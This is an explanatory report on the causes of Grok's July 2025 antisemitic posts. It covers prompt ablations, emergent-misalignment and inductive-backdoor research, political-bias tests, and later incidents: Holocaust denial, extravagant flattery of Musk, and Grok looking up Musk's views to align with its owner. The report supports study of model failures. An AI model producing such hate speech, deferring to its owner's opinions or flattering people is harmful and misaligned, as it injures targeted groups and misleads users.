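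The Times replay may also contain a test of a single line. According to heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*, the answers grew steadily more conservative from May onward, except that the first update after the antisemitic posts moved them sharply to the left and a later update reversed this within days. Late on July 8, xAI had deleted the line permitting politically incorrect claims from the published prompt and left other recent changes in place. If the Times replayed that version, it in effect ran an ablation of the line, and the line had a large effect on Grok's politics. With the July 8 version, Grok answered that there are "potentially infinite" genders, but with the July 11 version it called that idea "subjective fluff" and counted two.

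### What the replay cannot settle

Political lean is a poor measure of whether a chatbot produces hate speech. A chatbot can favor lower taxes without insulting anyone, and one that praised Hitler in a few of every thousand answers could score the same on 41 survey questions as one that never did.

The survey questions also reached the model through the paid interface, without a hostile thread, a troll's screenshot or the bot's own earlier jokes. xAI's explanation of the July 8 posts depends on that context, because an instruction to reflect the tone of a post has little effect when the post is a pollster's question.

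The Times's replay did not include the three deprecated lines that xAI blamed, which were never in the published prompt history. According to The Decoder, the replay used the prompts of May 16, July 6, July 8, July 11 and July 15. The Times therefore tested instructions that xAI had chosen to give Grok, and its results cannot confirm or refute xAI's account of the deprecated lines.

Comparing the prompts shows the effect of the prompt change only if the model stayed the same. Grok 4 replaced Grok 3 on July 9, in the middle of the period, and the July 11 prompt may have been written for the newer model. Running both prompts on one model would keep the comparison fair, but it would not exactly recreate what users saw.

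Even so, the replay is much better evidence than comparing the public bot's answers before and after one of Musk's complaints. WBUR (2025), a public radio station, describes how a user asked Grok for the greatest threat to Western civilization and got the answer "misinformation and disinformation". Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the new answer was low fertility rates. An edited prompt could explain the overnight change, but so could Grok's ability to search X, where it could have found Musk's complaint and his years of posts about birth rates. The replay avoids much of this ambiguity because the reporters chose which prompt the model received.

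### Why an ablation cannot clear the model

xAI's own tests followed the same logic as the Times replay and came closer to the actual failure, since the company had the threads, the software and the old lines. It published three lines and no counts. In the passage of the apology that Willison quotes, xAI wrote that it had set out to find the "main culprits", a phrase that leaves room for minor ones.

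Deleting one line at a time can miss lines that have the same effect. If two instructions each encourage offensive claims, removing either one leaves the other in place, so both look harmless. The July 8 prompt probably contained a similar pair: the published line permitting politically incorrect claims and the old line about offending politically correct people.

A larger limitation is that every run of an ablation uses the same model. The table below uses invented numbers to show why this matters. It gives hateful replies per thousand when two models answer the same thousand hostile threads, once with an ordinary prompt and once with some old lines added.

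| Invented figures | Ordinary prompt | Ordinary prompt plus old lines |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 60 |
| Model B | 1 | 3 |

The company that makes Model A counts 60 hateful replies per thousand with the old lines in the prompt and 2 after removing them, a 97% drop. It correctly announces that the old lines caused the posts. But keeping the old lines and switching to Model B would have cut the count from 60 to 3, a 95% drop, so changing the model would have prevented almost as much harm as changing the prompt. The two percentages add up to far more than 100 because most of the harm required both the old lines and a model susceptible to them, and there is no sensible way to divide the harm between the two.

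If Model B's invented rate with the old lines were instead 55 hateful replies per thousand, the lines would be dangerous for either model, and the maker of Model A could reasonably argue that its model was not unusual. But in its own ablation, the company would still measure 60 with the lines and 2 without. Because it never tested Model B, it cannot know which case it is in.

Even at two hateful replies per thousand under the ordinary prompt, a bot that answered 50,000 posts (also an invented figure) would write 100 hateful replies, compared with 3,000 with the old lines. Grok's reply about Jewish executives on July 6, more than a day before the old lines became active, is evidence that its real rate under the ordinary prompt was above zero.

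Outsiders cannot settle this for Grok without the full prompt of July 8, but they can try the lines xAI quoted on any model.

### The blamed lines in another company's model

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested two of the three lines on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They combined the line about offending politically correct people with the one about reflecting the tone of a post in a system prompt. Then they asked eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and collected 100 answers to each. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, judged whether the answers were misaligned, meaning roughly harmful, deceptive or hostile to people.

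The researchers compared three versions of GPT-4.1: the model as OpenAI released it, one with extra training on secure computer code, and one with extra training on insecure code. Every insecure-code example included the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", which was meant to account for the bad code so that the model would not become malicious in general. This seemed to work when there was no system prompt, as these models behaved much better than ones trained without the instruction. But when the researchers added the two lines from xAI's list, misaligned answers became common. Even "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which resembles another line in xAI's old block, also produced misaligned answers. Rates in the insecure-code models reached 31%, though that peak may have come from the "evil" instruction itself. The prompts did not cause misaligned answers in the other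 two versions.

The same words had no effect on one version of GPT-4.1 and a large effect on another, so real models show the pattern in the invented table. This also weakens the reassurance xAI could take from the Times result for Grok without its prompts. Dubiński's models also looked fine without instructions, and a developer who tested them only that way would have cleared them.

The experiment does not show that Grok resembled the damaged version. Nobody has shown that xAI trained Grok on anything like this material, and the answers were generally misaligned, not specifically antisemitic. The researchers also left out the line about replying like a human, and they tested the instruction to reflect the post with a neutral question instead of a hostile thread. The untouched GPT-4.1's good behavior is therefore weak evidence that it would have resisted the trolls of July 8. *An Emergent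 Mirage (2026)* found that the effects of such narrow training are brittle and can depend on details as superficial as the length of the training answers.

Chance in training can matter as well. In a related experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained copies of GPT-4.1 to have a hidden Hitler persona that a particular answer format could bring out. The training was the same for each copy apart from random variation. When asked their names in that format, with the system prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some copies never claimed to be Hitler and others did so up to 90% of the time. A company that tests a prompt line on one version of its model therefore learns little about how the next version will respond.

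### Several companies' models under one prompt

The opposite experiment keeps the instructions fixed and changes the model. Promptfoo, which makes software for testing language models, gave Grok 4 and three competing models 2,500 political statements and had other models grade the answers from 0 (strongly right-wing) to 1 (strongly left-wing). It instructed the four models to agree or disagree in one clear sentence and not to hedge.

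| Model | Average score | Share of answers at either extreme |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.745 | 30.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.718 | 57.8% |
| Grok 4 | 0.655 | 67.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.646 | 38.7% |

Promptfoo's *Evaluating political bias in LLMs* reports that Grok 4 was left of center on average, almost level with Claude. It also reports that Grok took strong positions, on one side or the other, more often than any other model tested, and that only 2.1% of its answers were centrist. The left-of-center average broadly agrees with what the Times found for Grok without its prompts.

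Promptfoo suggests that xAI's instruction to be politically incorrect may have made Grok contrarian. That is doubtful, because the test ran through the paid interface with Promptfoo's own instructions. Grok 4 may simply have given more extreme answers than its rivals when told not to hedge. If Grok 3 did the same, an instruction to tell it like it is would have been riskier for Grok than for Claude. But Promptfoo tested Grok 4, and telling any model not to hedge pushes it toward the extremes, so this is only weak evidence.

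The Anti-Defamation League, an American group that fights antisemitism, ran the same tests on six chatbots between August and October 2025. The Algemeiner's *ADL Ranks Grok as the Worst AI Chatbot at Detecting Antisemitism* gives Claude 80 points, ChatGPT 57 and Grok 21, the lowest score. Recognizing antisemitism is a different skill from refraining from it, but a model that is bad at recognizing it is less likely to detect when a thread or an instruction is leading toward it.

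CNN correspondent Hadas Gold tested something closer to Grok's behavior in July. She paid for the upgraded versions of Grok, Gemini and ChatGPT and prompted them to be antisemitic. Mediaite's *CNN Correspondent Directs Grok AI to Adopt ‘White Nationalist Tone’ During Experiment* reports that she got Grok to adopt that tone after some trying. She had no access to Grok's system prompt, so an ordinary user's requests were enough. This was one reporter's informal attempt, so it gives no rates and cannot show how much easier Grok was to persuade than the others.

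### Hostile examples in the conversation

Researchers knew before 2025 that instructions could make a chatbot play an unpleasant character. *Toxicity in ChatGPT (2023)* collected toxic replies that ChatGPT wrote after being assigned the personas of well-known people. In one example, ChatGPT played Indira Gandhi and refused a request because it conflicted with equality for people of every sexual orientation, yet the reply still scored 0.40 for toxicity. Anyone counting hateful replies, as xAI did for its ablations, has to check that the method distinguishes them from refusals to write hateful content.

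xAI's explanation for July relied on more than a persona. It claimed that the old lines made Grok put earlier posts in a thread ahead of answering responsibly. *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, an October 2025 paper by Afonin and colleagues, studied a similar conflict. They put examples of bad behavior on one narrow subject into the text a model received, and its answers on unrelated subjects became harmful too, although its weights had not changed. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, summarize their explanation as a conflict between staying safe and following the context. Instructions that put the context first made the effect stronger, which is close to what xAI described three months before the paper appeared.

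Liu and colleagues then tested whether harmful text is enough by itself to cause harmful answers. They gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview the same eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports in two ways, either as examples of how an assistant answers or as documents to consult. They asked 64 general questions and repeated the procedure with ten different sets of advice. The rate of harmful answers stayed below 1% with the documents and was about 30 percentage points higher with the examples.

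An instruction could remove that protection. When the researchers told Gemini to continue the style and attitude of the documents on finance, harmful answers went from none to 68%. The same kind of instruction produced no harmful answers when the documents gave safe advice. So the harmful answers required both bad material in the conversation and an instruction to continue in the same manner. xAI's old instruction to reflect the tone of a post is of this kind, and on July 8 trolls supplied the bad material. The experiment is good independent support for the mechanism described in xAI's apology, although reckless financial advice is very different from praise of Hitler.

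The results for other models are less helpful to xAI. Grok 4.1 gave harmful answers 10.9 percentage points more often with the examples in its prompt than with the documents on finance, and 12.5 points more often when the examples contained false beliefs. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no such effect. Claude Opus 4.8 was also the main judge of the answers, but human reviewers who did not know which condition they were rating confirmed the main contrasts. Grok 4.1 came out four months after the scandal, so its susceptibility is only indirect evidence about Grok 3. The comparison does show that models from different companies can respond very differently to the same text, which xAI's ablations could not test.

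Grok 4.1's rate of harmful answers also depended on where the reckless financial advice came from. When the advice was in its own earlier answers and the researchers told it to continue in that style, it gave harmful answers 35.2% of the time. When the same advice came from a tool's output, the rate was under 2%. Without the instruction to continue, rates were low in both cases. If Grok 3 behaved similarly, the bot's own posts in a thread were more likely to lead it to harmful answers than anything it found by searching. This fits how Grok kept returning to Cindy Steinberg's surname after its first remark about it.

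Prompts can also protect a model. In another test, Liu and colleagues wrote user messages telling the model to continue in the harmful style, and these succeeded 40% to 56% of the time. Adding a system message that marked the material as untrusted evidence reduced the rate to zero in all four versions of the test, each with 105 answers. The new instructions xAI gave Grok in July, which told it to distrust X users' views and avoid people trying to manipulate it, are similar, so there is reason to think they could work. The researchers caution that they did not try attacks designed to get around the system message.

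## Evidence about Grok's training

Musk expressed less confidence in the system prompt than xAI did in its apology. On July 12, 2025, within a day of that apology, he wrote on X that it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both a left-wing Grok and MechaHitler. He said several hours of work on the system prompt had not solved the problem because "there is too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level," meaning the underlying model. He promised that the next foundation model, V7, would be much better because xAI was being far more selective about its training data. Maginative reprints the post.

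The post is the plainest statement by anyone in charge of Grok that training was part of the problem. But it doesn't identify any data or give examples, so it is weak evidence about the model. Better evidence comes from what xAI and others have disclosed about Grok's training, and from experiments on other models.

### Can Musk and the apology both be right?

Musk's remark is compatible with the apology's claim that the cause was independent of the model if the two statements explain different things. The apology explained why Grok's behavior changed on the night of July 7, and a code update accounts for that well. Musk was explaining why Grok was so hard to steer in general. The model could have learned to produce extreme material during training, and the ordinary prompt could have suppressed most of it until the old lines took effect. In that case the model was still one of the causes of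 Grok's posts.

Musk may also have been talking about a different model. Grok 4 had replaced Grok 3 three days before his post, and he may have spent those hours working on Grok 4's prompt. If so, his remark is weaker evidence about what happened on July 8, although the two models probably learned from much of the same internet text.

The less charitable explanation is that Musk was promoting V7, his next product, and so had a reason to call the current model flawed. Only two days earlier, in a post that PC Gamer quotes, he had blamed a "system prompt regression". The phrase "coming in" also makes the garbage sound outside xAI's control, although the company had chosen what to train on.

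On July 13 Musk described the garbage in more detail. He wrote that the internet had a "vast mountain" of left-wing nonsense and a much smaller right-wing one, with little in the middle. He added, "The right doesn't write very much!" If he is correct, training pulls Grok to the left, xAI uses prompts to pull it back, and MechaHitler resulted from pulling too hard. This would explain why he mentioned both failures in one sentence. It doesn't fit the apology well, because xAI described the old lines as an accident, not an overdone correction.

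xAI was more open about Grok 4's habit of looking up Musk's opinions. When it changed the prompt to stop this, it noted that a fix to the underlying model was in the works, according to The Decoder. So in mid-July the company regarded a prompt edit as a temporary repair for something the model had learned. It promised no such repair in its apology for the antisemitic posts.

### What xAI trained Grok on

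Most of the specific information about Grok's training comes from Musk's own statements and from the press.

| Claim | Where it comes from | Status |
|---|---|---|
| X may share public posts with xAI for training | X's help page | Confirmed, but not the amount or the selection |
| xAI trained Grok partly on X posts | Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute | An outside expert's statement |
| Musk asked X users for "politically incorrect" facts to train on | Musk's own post | The request is confirmed, any use of the replies is not |
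| xAI's guidance to its human raters warned against "woke ideology" | Press report based on internal documents | Reported |
| xAI learned from the outputs of OpenAI's models | Musk's testimony in court | Confirmed, "partly" |
| xAI retrained Grok between the June request and July 8 | Nobody has documented it | Unknown |

Training on X would matter because of what people post there. Michigan Public reports that after Musk bought the platform, he reinstated the accounts of avowed white supremacists and cut much of the trust and safety staff, and that antisemitic hate speech surged in the months after the reinstatements. Training data drawn from X posts written after 2022 would have contained more of this material than data drawn from older posts.

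Hateful text also appears elsewhere on the web. Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026), in *Beyond the pale*, searched for extremist documents in Dolma, a public collection of about 3 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) built to train open models. They had language models classify a random sample of 200,000 documents and another model, GPT-4o mini, recheck the hits. The most cautious classifier found 390 documents that met at least one definition of extremism. GPT-4o mini confirmed 217 of them, or roughly one in 900 of the documents sampled. Mattheis, an expert on extremist speech, then read 30 of the confirmed documents. Ten contained extremist narratives, nine of them right-wing, and six more were hate speech without such narratives.

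The researchers estimate that Dolma contains hundreds of thousands of extremist or hateful documents. They call this a lower bound because they had no good way to count the ones their classifiers missed. They think it highly probable that most general-purpose models have learned from the same documents. xAI keeps Grok's training data secret, but it would have had to filter the web unusually well to exclude them.

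If nearly every model was trained on this material, Musk's argument can explain how Grok learned neo-Nazi codes and memes, but not why Grok in particular posted them. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics, told NPR that the July posts did not surprise him, because developers initially train such models on unfiltered online data. He also noted that language models produced many toxic outbursts before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Developers have since put much more work into cleaning data and training models to refuse. So if Grok's training differed from its rivals' in a way that mattered, the difference was more likely in post-training than in the pretraining data.

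In June 2025 Musk was annoyed that Grok had called right-wing political violence since 2016 more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence, an answer that NPR says is accurate. He vowed to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and asked X users for things that are "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" to train Grok on. Czopek found that the replies included claims that secondhand smoke isn't real, that Michelle Obama is a man and that COVID-19 vaccines caused millions of unexplained deaths.

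There is no evidence that any of these replies were used to train Grok. The few weeks between the request and the July posts were enough time for a round of post-training, and Musk announced on July 4 that xAI had improved Grok but didn't say how. But he made the request while talking about the next version, so the replies were more likely used for Grok 4 or a later model, if xAI used them at all.

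xAI also employs people to label data and teach Grok how to answer. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk's Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* reports that these "AI tutors" were the company's biggest team, with about 1,500 people, until xAI dismissed at least 500 of them on one Friday night in September 2025. Business Insider had reported early that year that internal guidance told the tutors to watch for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture" in Grok's answers. xAI has not published the guidance.

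Telling tutors to mark down progressive clichés might slightly encourage antisemitic answers, even though it doesn't tell tutors to reward them. Suppose a user asks whether some ethnic group is dishonest, and Grok answers that such generalizations are unfair and that people should examine their biases. A tutor who dislikes the lecture about bias gives the answer a low score. Because the score applies to the whole answer, the model may learn to leave out the objection to the generalization along with the lecture. Nobody has shown that this happened at xAI.

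Distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers, is an unlikely source of Grok's praise for Hitler. Musk testified in 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, that xAI had used OpenAI's models this way. LatestLY's *Elon Musk Admits xAI Used OpenAI Models for Grok Training* reports that he first called distillation a general practice among AI companies and then said that xAI had "partly" done it. His answer doesn't specify which versions of Grok were involved. A model that imitates ChatGPT would pick up some of its habits, including its caution and its politics, so distillation is a plausible source of the left-wing answers that irritated Musk.

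### How a little training can change a model's character

The available documentation of Grok's training doesn't mention Hitler, so the case that training caused the posts depends on tamer material being able to produce extreme behavior. Jan Betley and colleagues showed in early 2025 that this can happen. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The resulting model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming and argued for enslaving humans, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

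Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and showed that it did not require training on code. They generated wrong answers to 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, and trained copies of GPT-4o on them. They then asked the copies 44 unrelated questions designed to bring out bad behavior. Training on any of the sets of bad advice had the effect, while training on the matching good advice did not. When a user needed money quickly, a copy trained on wrong advice about cars recommended robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme or counterfeiting.

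According to *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), the usual explanation is that a model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, during pretraining, and post-training brings out and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. Training on bad advice then makes a worse character more likely, because such a character would give that advice, and the rest of that character's personality comes with it. The paper argues that fine-tuning may also damage the model's whole repertoire of characters.

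Wang and colleagues looked for features inside GPT-4o that represent characters. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, and checked which of 2.1 million features had become more active after the bad training. They then turned candidate features up and down, much as Anthropic had done with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Ten features had the strongest control over the bad behavior. The most important one, which the researchers call the "toxic persona", responds most strongly in pretraining text to quotes from morally questionable characters. Turning it up made the ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and turning it down made the badly trained copies behave better.

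Several of the other features respond to sarcasm and satire. This may be relevant to Grok, because Musk advertised its sense of humor, xAI offered users an "unhinged" style, and MechaHitler began as a joke. A chatbot trained to mock people might be closer to these characters than a polite one, but this is a guess based on features inside a different company's model.

Anthropic researchers have taken a related approach with persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. Finding one doesn't require a sparse autoencoder, and researchers can use it to monitor whether a model is drifting toward the trait or to push the model back.

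Later experiments make it more likely that the characters are there before the bad training starts. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) fine-tuned a single 14-billion-parameter model on a narrow set of bad examples, which made 27.7% of its answers misaligned. Blocking a small set of internal directions throughout the training reduced the rate to zero, while blocking random directions made no difference. Adding those same internal directions to a model that had received no bad training produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. However, the blocking also prevented the model from learning the narrow task, so it may have stopped more than the change of character.

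*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley et al., December 2025) describes the experiment that most resembles the July scandal. The researchers trained a model on individually harmless facts that matched Hitler's biography, and the model took on a Hitler persona. A filter that checked each example for hate speech would not have removed any of them.

This experiment suggests one way Musk's request could have led to a far-right Grok, even if xAI had discarded every false reply. Every "politically incorrect" fact in a collection could be accurate, and the collection could still resemble the writing of the kind of person who gathers such facts. A model that learned to supply them might also learn the opinions that usually go with them. However, the researchers chose facts that pointed to one man, whereas replies from X would not consistently point to one person. The experiment shows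 that the effect is possible, but not that it is likely to happen by chance.

### How much of this applies to Grok

None of these experiments tested the Grok model that was on X in July 2025. xAI has not released that model's weights, so outsiders cannot look for a toxic persona in it. The researchers measured general malice, such as a wish to harm or control people. They did not test separately for antisemitism, which may rise and fall with malice.

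The effect also depends on the amount of bad data. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, the model began to misbehave once bad answers made up 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code. xAI is unlikely to have devoted a quarter of its post-training to provocative posts. But at only 5% bad data, the toxic persona feature was already clearly more active, though the model still scored zero on the test for misbehavior. A model can therefore pass such a test after moving some way toward a bad character. Grok 3 could have been in that condition in early July, unnoticed until an instruction pushed it further. In an experiment by Dubiński and colleagues that followed this pattern, the lines xAI blamed corrupted a damaged copy of GPT-4.1 but not the original.

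A stronger objection is that ordinary human writing does not seem to cause the effect. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on several human-written datasets, including faulty code and bad answers to math problems. Some models gave harmful answers, but mainly when they had also become incoherent. Among the coherent models, less than 1% of answers were misaligned. However, these datasets contained mistakes but little malice, so they are a poor stand-in for posts on X.

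In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four openly available models, none from xAI, on harmful advice about medicine, law and security. The models then gave misaligned answers between 17% and 35% of the time. The researchers identified the internal features responsible and searched a million web documents for those that activated the features most strongly. They found stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and many blogs and opinion posts on political subjects.

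They then fine-tuned three of the models on the documents they had found, which mostly made the models incoherent. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, in a model that wrote nonsense about a third of the time. When they instead fine-tuned on questions and answers that GPT-4o mini had written from the same documents, the rate reached 10.4%, with much less nonsense. Questions and answers based on randomly chosen documents produced a rate of 4.0% in the same model, so the subject matter contributed as well as the format.

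This evidence counts against the simplest version of the training theory, in which Grok read too many bad posts on X and began writing similar ones. It fits better with a version in which xAI had a model rewrite such material into polished answers for Grok to imitate. xAI lists data it generated among its sources for Grok 4, and only a machine could carry out Musk's plan to rewrite all human knowledge. Nobody has shown that xAI applied the plan to the model on X in July, or that the generated data contained anything objectionable.

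Vetter and colleagues could not tell whether their generated examples worked because a machine had written them or because they were in question-and-answer format. If the format was the reason, X threads would be riskier training material than blog posts, because they are full of short exchanges in which one person asks and another replies.

xAI could run the decisive test in an afternoon if it had kept the old versions of its model, as developers normally do. It would send the July 8 threads, with the old prompt lines in place, to the Grok 3 of February, May and July. If all three wrote equally hateful replies, nothing xAI did to the model that summer was responsible. If only the July version did, the apology left out half of the explanation.

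### The speed of the change

The timing is the best evidence that training did not cause the posts. Grok's behavior became much worse within hours on the night of July 7, and the posts ended the next afternoon. xAI announced no new training on either date, and a retrained model would normally have taken days to deploy.

This argument is much stronger for the start of the episode than for its end. A new version of the model could have gone live at 11 p.m. on Monday only if xAI had released it with the code update. That would make the company's account false, not just incomplete, and no evidence suggests it happened. However, the posts stopped because xAI switched off the bot's text replies, which would have worked whatever the cause. Grok 4 then replaced the previous model, a change that Czopek says xAI had planned before the scandal, so Grok's better behavior afterwards doesn't show whether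 the model or the prompt was at fault.

Corrective training can also be quick. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code and repaired it with about 120 examples of secure code. A similar number of correct answers about health nearly repaired it. A company could run training on that scale in much less than a day, which makes the Grok account's July 8 promise that xAI could quickly update the model more plausible. Releasing such a model without days of testing would have been reckless, but a company facing a scandal over posts about Hitler might have considered it.

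Training could have contributed more gradually, since the strange replies of the weekend came before the old prompt lines were active. The improvement Musk had announced may have consisted entirely of new instructions. Or xAI may have adjusted the model and the prompt together, which is normal for a developer, and the change to the model would not have appeared on GitHub.

There is hardly any evidence that training caused Grok's South Africa replies in May. They disappeared within hours, and Musk's remark about garbage did not concern them.

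### Grok's left-leaning answers

Grok's answers to ordinary political questions are mostly not what we would expect if xAI had trained it to be a right-wing extremist. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports the results of a 2026 Washington Post test that put political questions to six chatbots and recorded whether each answer gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones or both.

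| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% |

Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model in the test, but it still gave left-leaning ones more often. Gab, whose founder had celebrated Grok's antisemitic posts, says it built its chatbot Arya on "Christian values and conservative principles", yet Arya gave a left-leaning argument twelve times as often as a right-leaning one. This suggests that changing a model's politics is difficult even for a company that openly wants to.

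The Decoder attributes Grok's left lean to xAI training it on the same data as other chatbots, or on their answers. Musk's testimony about distillation makes training on their answers more plausible than it would have been in 2025. The results are also consistent with his complaint about the large amount of left-wing text, and with the New York Times replay, in which some of Grok's answers moved left while xAI was trying to move it right.

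The test is good evidence that xAI has not trained Grok to be consistently right-wing. It is weaker evidence about Grok in July 2025, because Grok 4.3 is a later model than the one that praised Hitler, and xAI had months to retrain Grok. More importantly, questions about taxes or the death penalty don't prompt a model to adopt a Nazi persona. A chatbot can recommend universal health care and still have a persona that would complete a joke about Jewish surnames. OpenAI's models similarly scored zero for misbehavior while their toxic persona was becoming more active. The Decoder also cautions that sorting answers into left and right may be too simple.

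Grok's answers on trans rights do suggest deliberate steering. They were exclusively right-leaning, matching Musk's public views, while on many other subjects Grok answered like its competitors. The Decoder concludes that someone intervened on at least some topics. Either a sentence in a prompt or a few hundred training examples could have this effect, and the answers alone do not show which method xAI used.

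## How Grok behaved after the fixes, and what outside inquiries found

If a few old lines in the prompt were the whole cause of Grok's July posts, deleting them should have ended this kind of failure. Within about a week of the posts, xAI had removed the old code, given the reply bot a new prompt and replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4. Because xAI changed so much at once, good behavior afterwards would be weak evidence about which part had been at fault. Later failures are more informative, because the deleted lines could not have caused them.

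### Grok 4's searches

By July 11, 2025, two days after Grok 4's release, users had noticed that it looked up Musk's opinions before answering contentious questions. According to The Decoder, several people asked Grok whom it supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict and demanded a one-word answer. Its reasoning log showed a search of X for Musk's posts mentioning Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas, and it then cited his stance. It also searched for his views on abortion and the First Amendment, but not when someone asked for the best type of mango. Users who asked whom "one" should support, rather than whom Grok supported, got a longer answer with a range of sources and tables of arguments for and against.

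The Grok 4 prompt did not tell the model to consult Musk. On contentious topics, it told the model to find sources "representing all parties and stakeholders". In the statement that Willison quotes, xAI said the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinions, but because it knew it was Grok 4 by xAI, it looked for what xAI or Musk had said "to align itself with the company". The prompt may have told Grok who made it, as xAI's earlier prompts did, but the model itself inferred that it should therefore agree with the company's owner.

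xAI more or less accepted this. By July 13 its developers had put a comment in the prompt saying that forming preferences from Musk's public statements was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI", next to their promise of a fix to the underlying model. The company had only just apologized for the Hitler posts and called their cause independent of the model. The two faults may well have had different causes. But xAI evidently knew by then that Grok could have political habits that nobody had written into its prompt.

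xAI changed only the prompt to fix the surname problem. In the new text, it told Grok that sources on the web and X "cannot be trusted" for any question about its "identity, behavior, or preferences" and that it should avoid searching. Willison notes that xAI later added the words "even when asked". Presumably users had found they could get around the rule by telling Grok to search.

The surname answer resembles the July posts. Grok took on a Nazi name because it treated text from X as a guide to its own identity, even without the three prompt lines that xAI had blamed for those posts. The searches for Musk's views were a different failure, since they led to deference rather than hatred. Both problems suggest that Grok's political trouble did not come only from its instructions. In xAI's favor, a few sentences in the prompt were, by its own account, enough to mitigate both quickly.

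### Praise for Musk in November 2025

On November 20, 2025, X users reported that Grok had begun to praise Musk extravagantly. It rated his overall fitness above LeBron James's, wrote that he could beat Mike Tyson at boxing, and put his intelligence on a par with Leonardo da Vinci's and Isaac Newton's. Users then competed to get sillier answers, and in one reply Grok wrote that Musk would have risen from the dead faster than Jesus. Musk wrote the next day that Grok had been "unfortunately manipulated by adversarial prompting". Many of the replies disappeared.

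Adversarial prompting means wording a request to trick a model into writing something it normally would not. The term fits the question about the resurrection, but it fits poorly when a user simply asks Grok to compare Musk with an athlete. Some of the praise also appeared in replies to prompts that had nothing to do with him. Musk's explanation also doesn't address why the trick worked so well when he was the subject. One could check this by asking Grok the same questions about another billionaire. If Grok also backed Jeff Bezos against Tyson, it was flattering whomever the user named. If it rejected the idea, the praise was specific to its owner.

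In November, Musk gave essentially the same explanation as on July 9, when he said Grok was "too compliant," and did not identify a prompt line, update or employee as the cause. He had dropped the July explanation within a day.

xAI released Grok 4.1 on November 17, after two weeks in which it had quietly tried the model on some of its users, compared the versions' answers and used the feedback to adjust Grok's behavior. On November 18 it updated its public prompt repository for the first time since September. Grok therefore had a new model and probably new instructions in the three days before its praise of Musk became news, and the timing doesn't show which was responsible. Early reviewers found Grok 4.1 more accommodating than its predecessor. Models trained on what people like do tend to flatter, but they would normally flatter the person they are talking to rather than Musk.

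The November episode therefore differed in content from July's and was much less harmful. It has more in common with the February instruction that shielded Musk from criticism and with Grok 4's tendency in July to look up his views. An employee wrote the February bias into the prompt, while the bias in Grok 4 came from the model. Nobody outside xAI knows whether the November bias came from the prompt or the model.

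If xAI was trying to make Grok loyal, the effect did not last or did not cover every subject. *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (Landymore, 2026) reported on November 9, 2026, that Grok had criticized its owner for his friendliness with a Nazi on X. This single exchange is weak evidence of how Grok usually answers.

### Holocaust denial and racist posts after July

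The most serious relapse also came in November 2025. According to *От оправдания нацизма до публикации сексуального контента*, a chronology of Grok's scandals in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ, Grok wrote in a French post that the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau had been used to disinfect against typhus with the pesticide Zyklon B, and that their ventilation systems suited this purpose and not mass murder. Staff at the Auschwitz museum spotted the post, complained that it broke X's rules, and supplied evidence of the killings. According to a Ukrainian report, Інше ТВ's *У Франції розслідують заперечення Голокосту чат-ботом Ілона Маска* (2025), Grok later wrote that its earlier information was untrue, and the post disappeared. Musk had not commented.

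The SS also used Zyklon B to kill lice, and Holocaust deniers have for decades used that fact to explain away the gas chambers. Grok must have got this argument from its training data, the thread or a search result. An instruction to be blunt or to distrust the media might make a model more likely to repeat it, but could not supply the detail about ventilation.

The relapse also casts doubt on the explanation of May's Holocaust answer. Grok's own replies blamed that answer on the unauthorized prompt change, and so, by one account, did xAI. Six months later, Grok went from doubting the number of victims to denying how they died, and this time xAI had announced no rogue edit. A simpler explanation is that Grok had a standing weakness on this subject that some conversations brought out, though the two incidents may have been unrelated accidents.

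Grok answers an enormous number of questions, so this one reply cannot show how often it went wrong. How serious the reply was also depends on the conversation before it. If a denier had already set out the argument and asked Grok to agree, this was the same imitation that xAI described in July, but without an instruction to imitate. If the question was neutral, the failure was worse. If xAI had removed the old lines from the prompt as it said, they were not there in either case.

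Grok's later correction is no better as evidence than its other accounts of itself. Musk had made this point that August, when X briefly suspended the Grok account. Grok's replies to users gave its comments on Gaza as the reason, but Musk replied that the suspension was "just a dumb error" and that Grok didn't know why it had happened.

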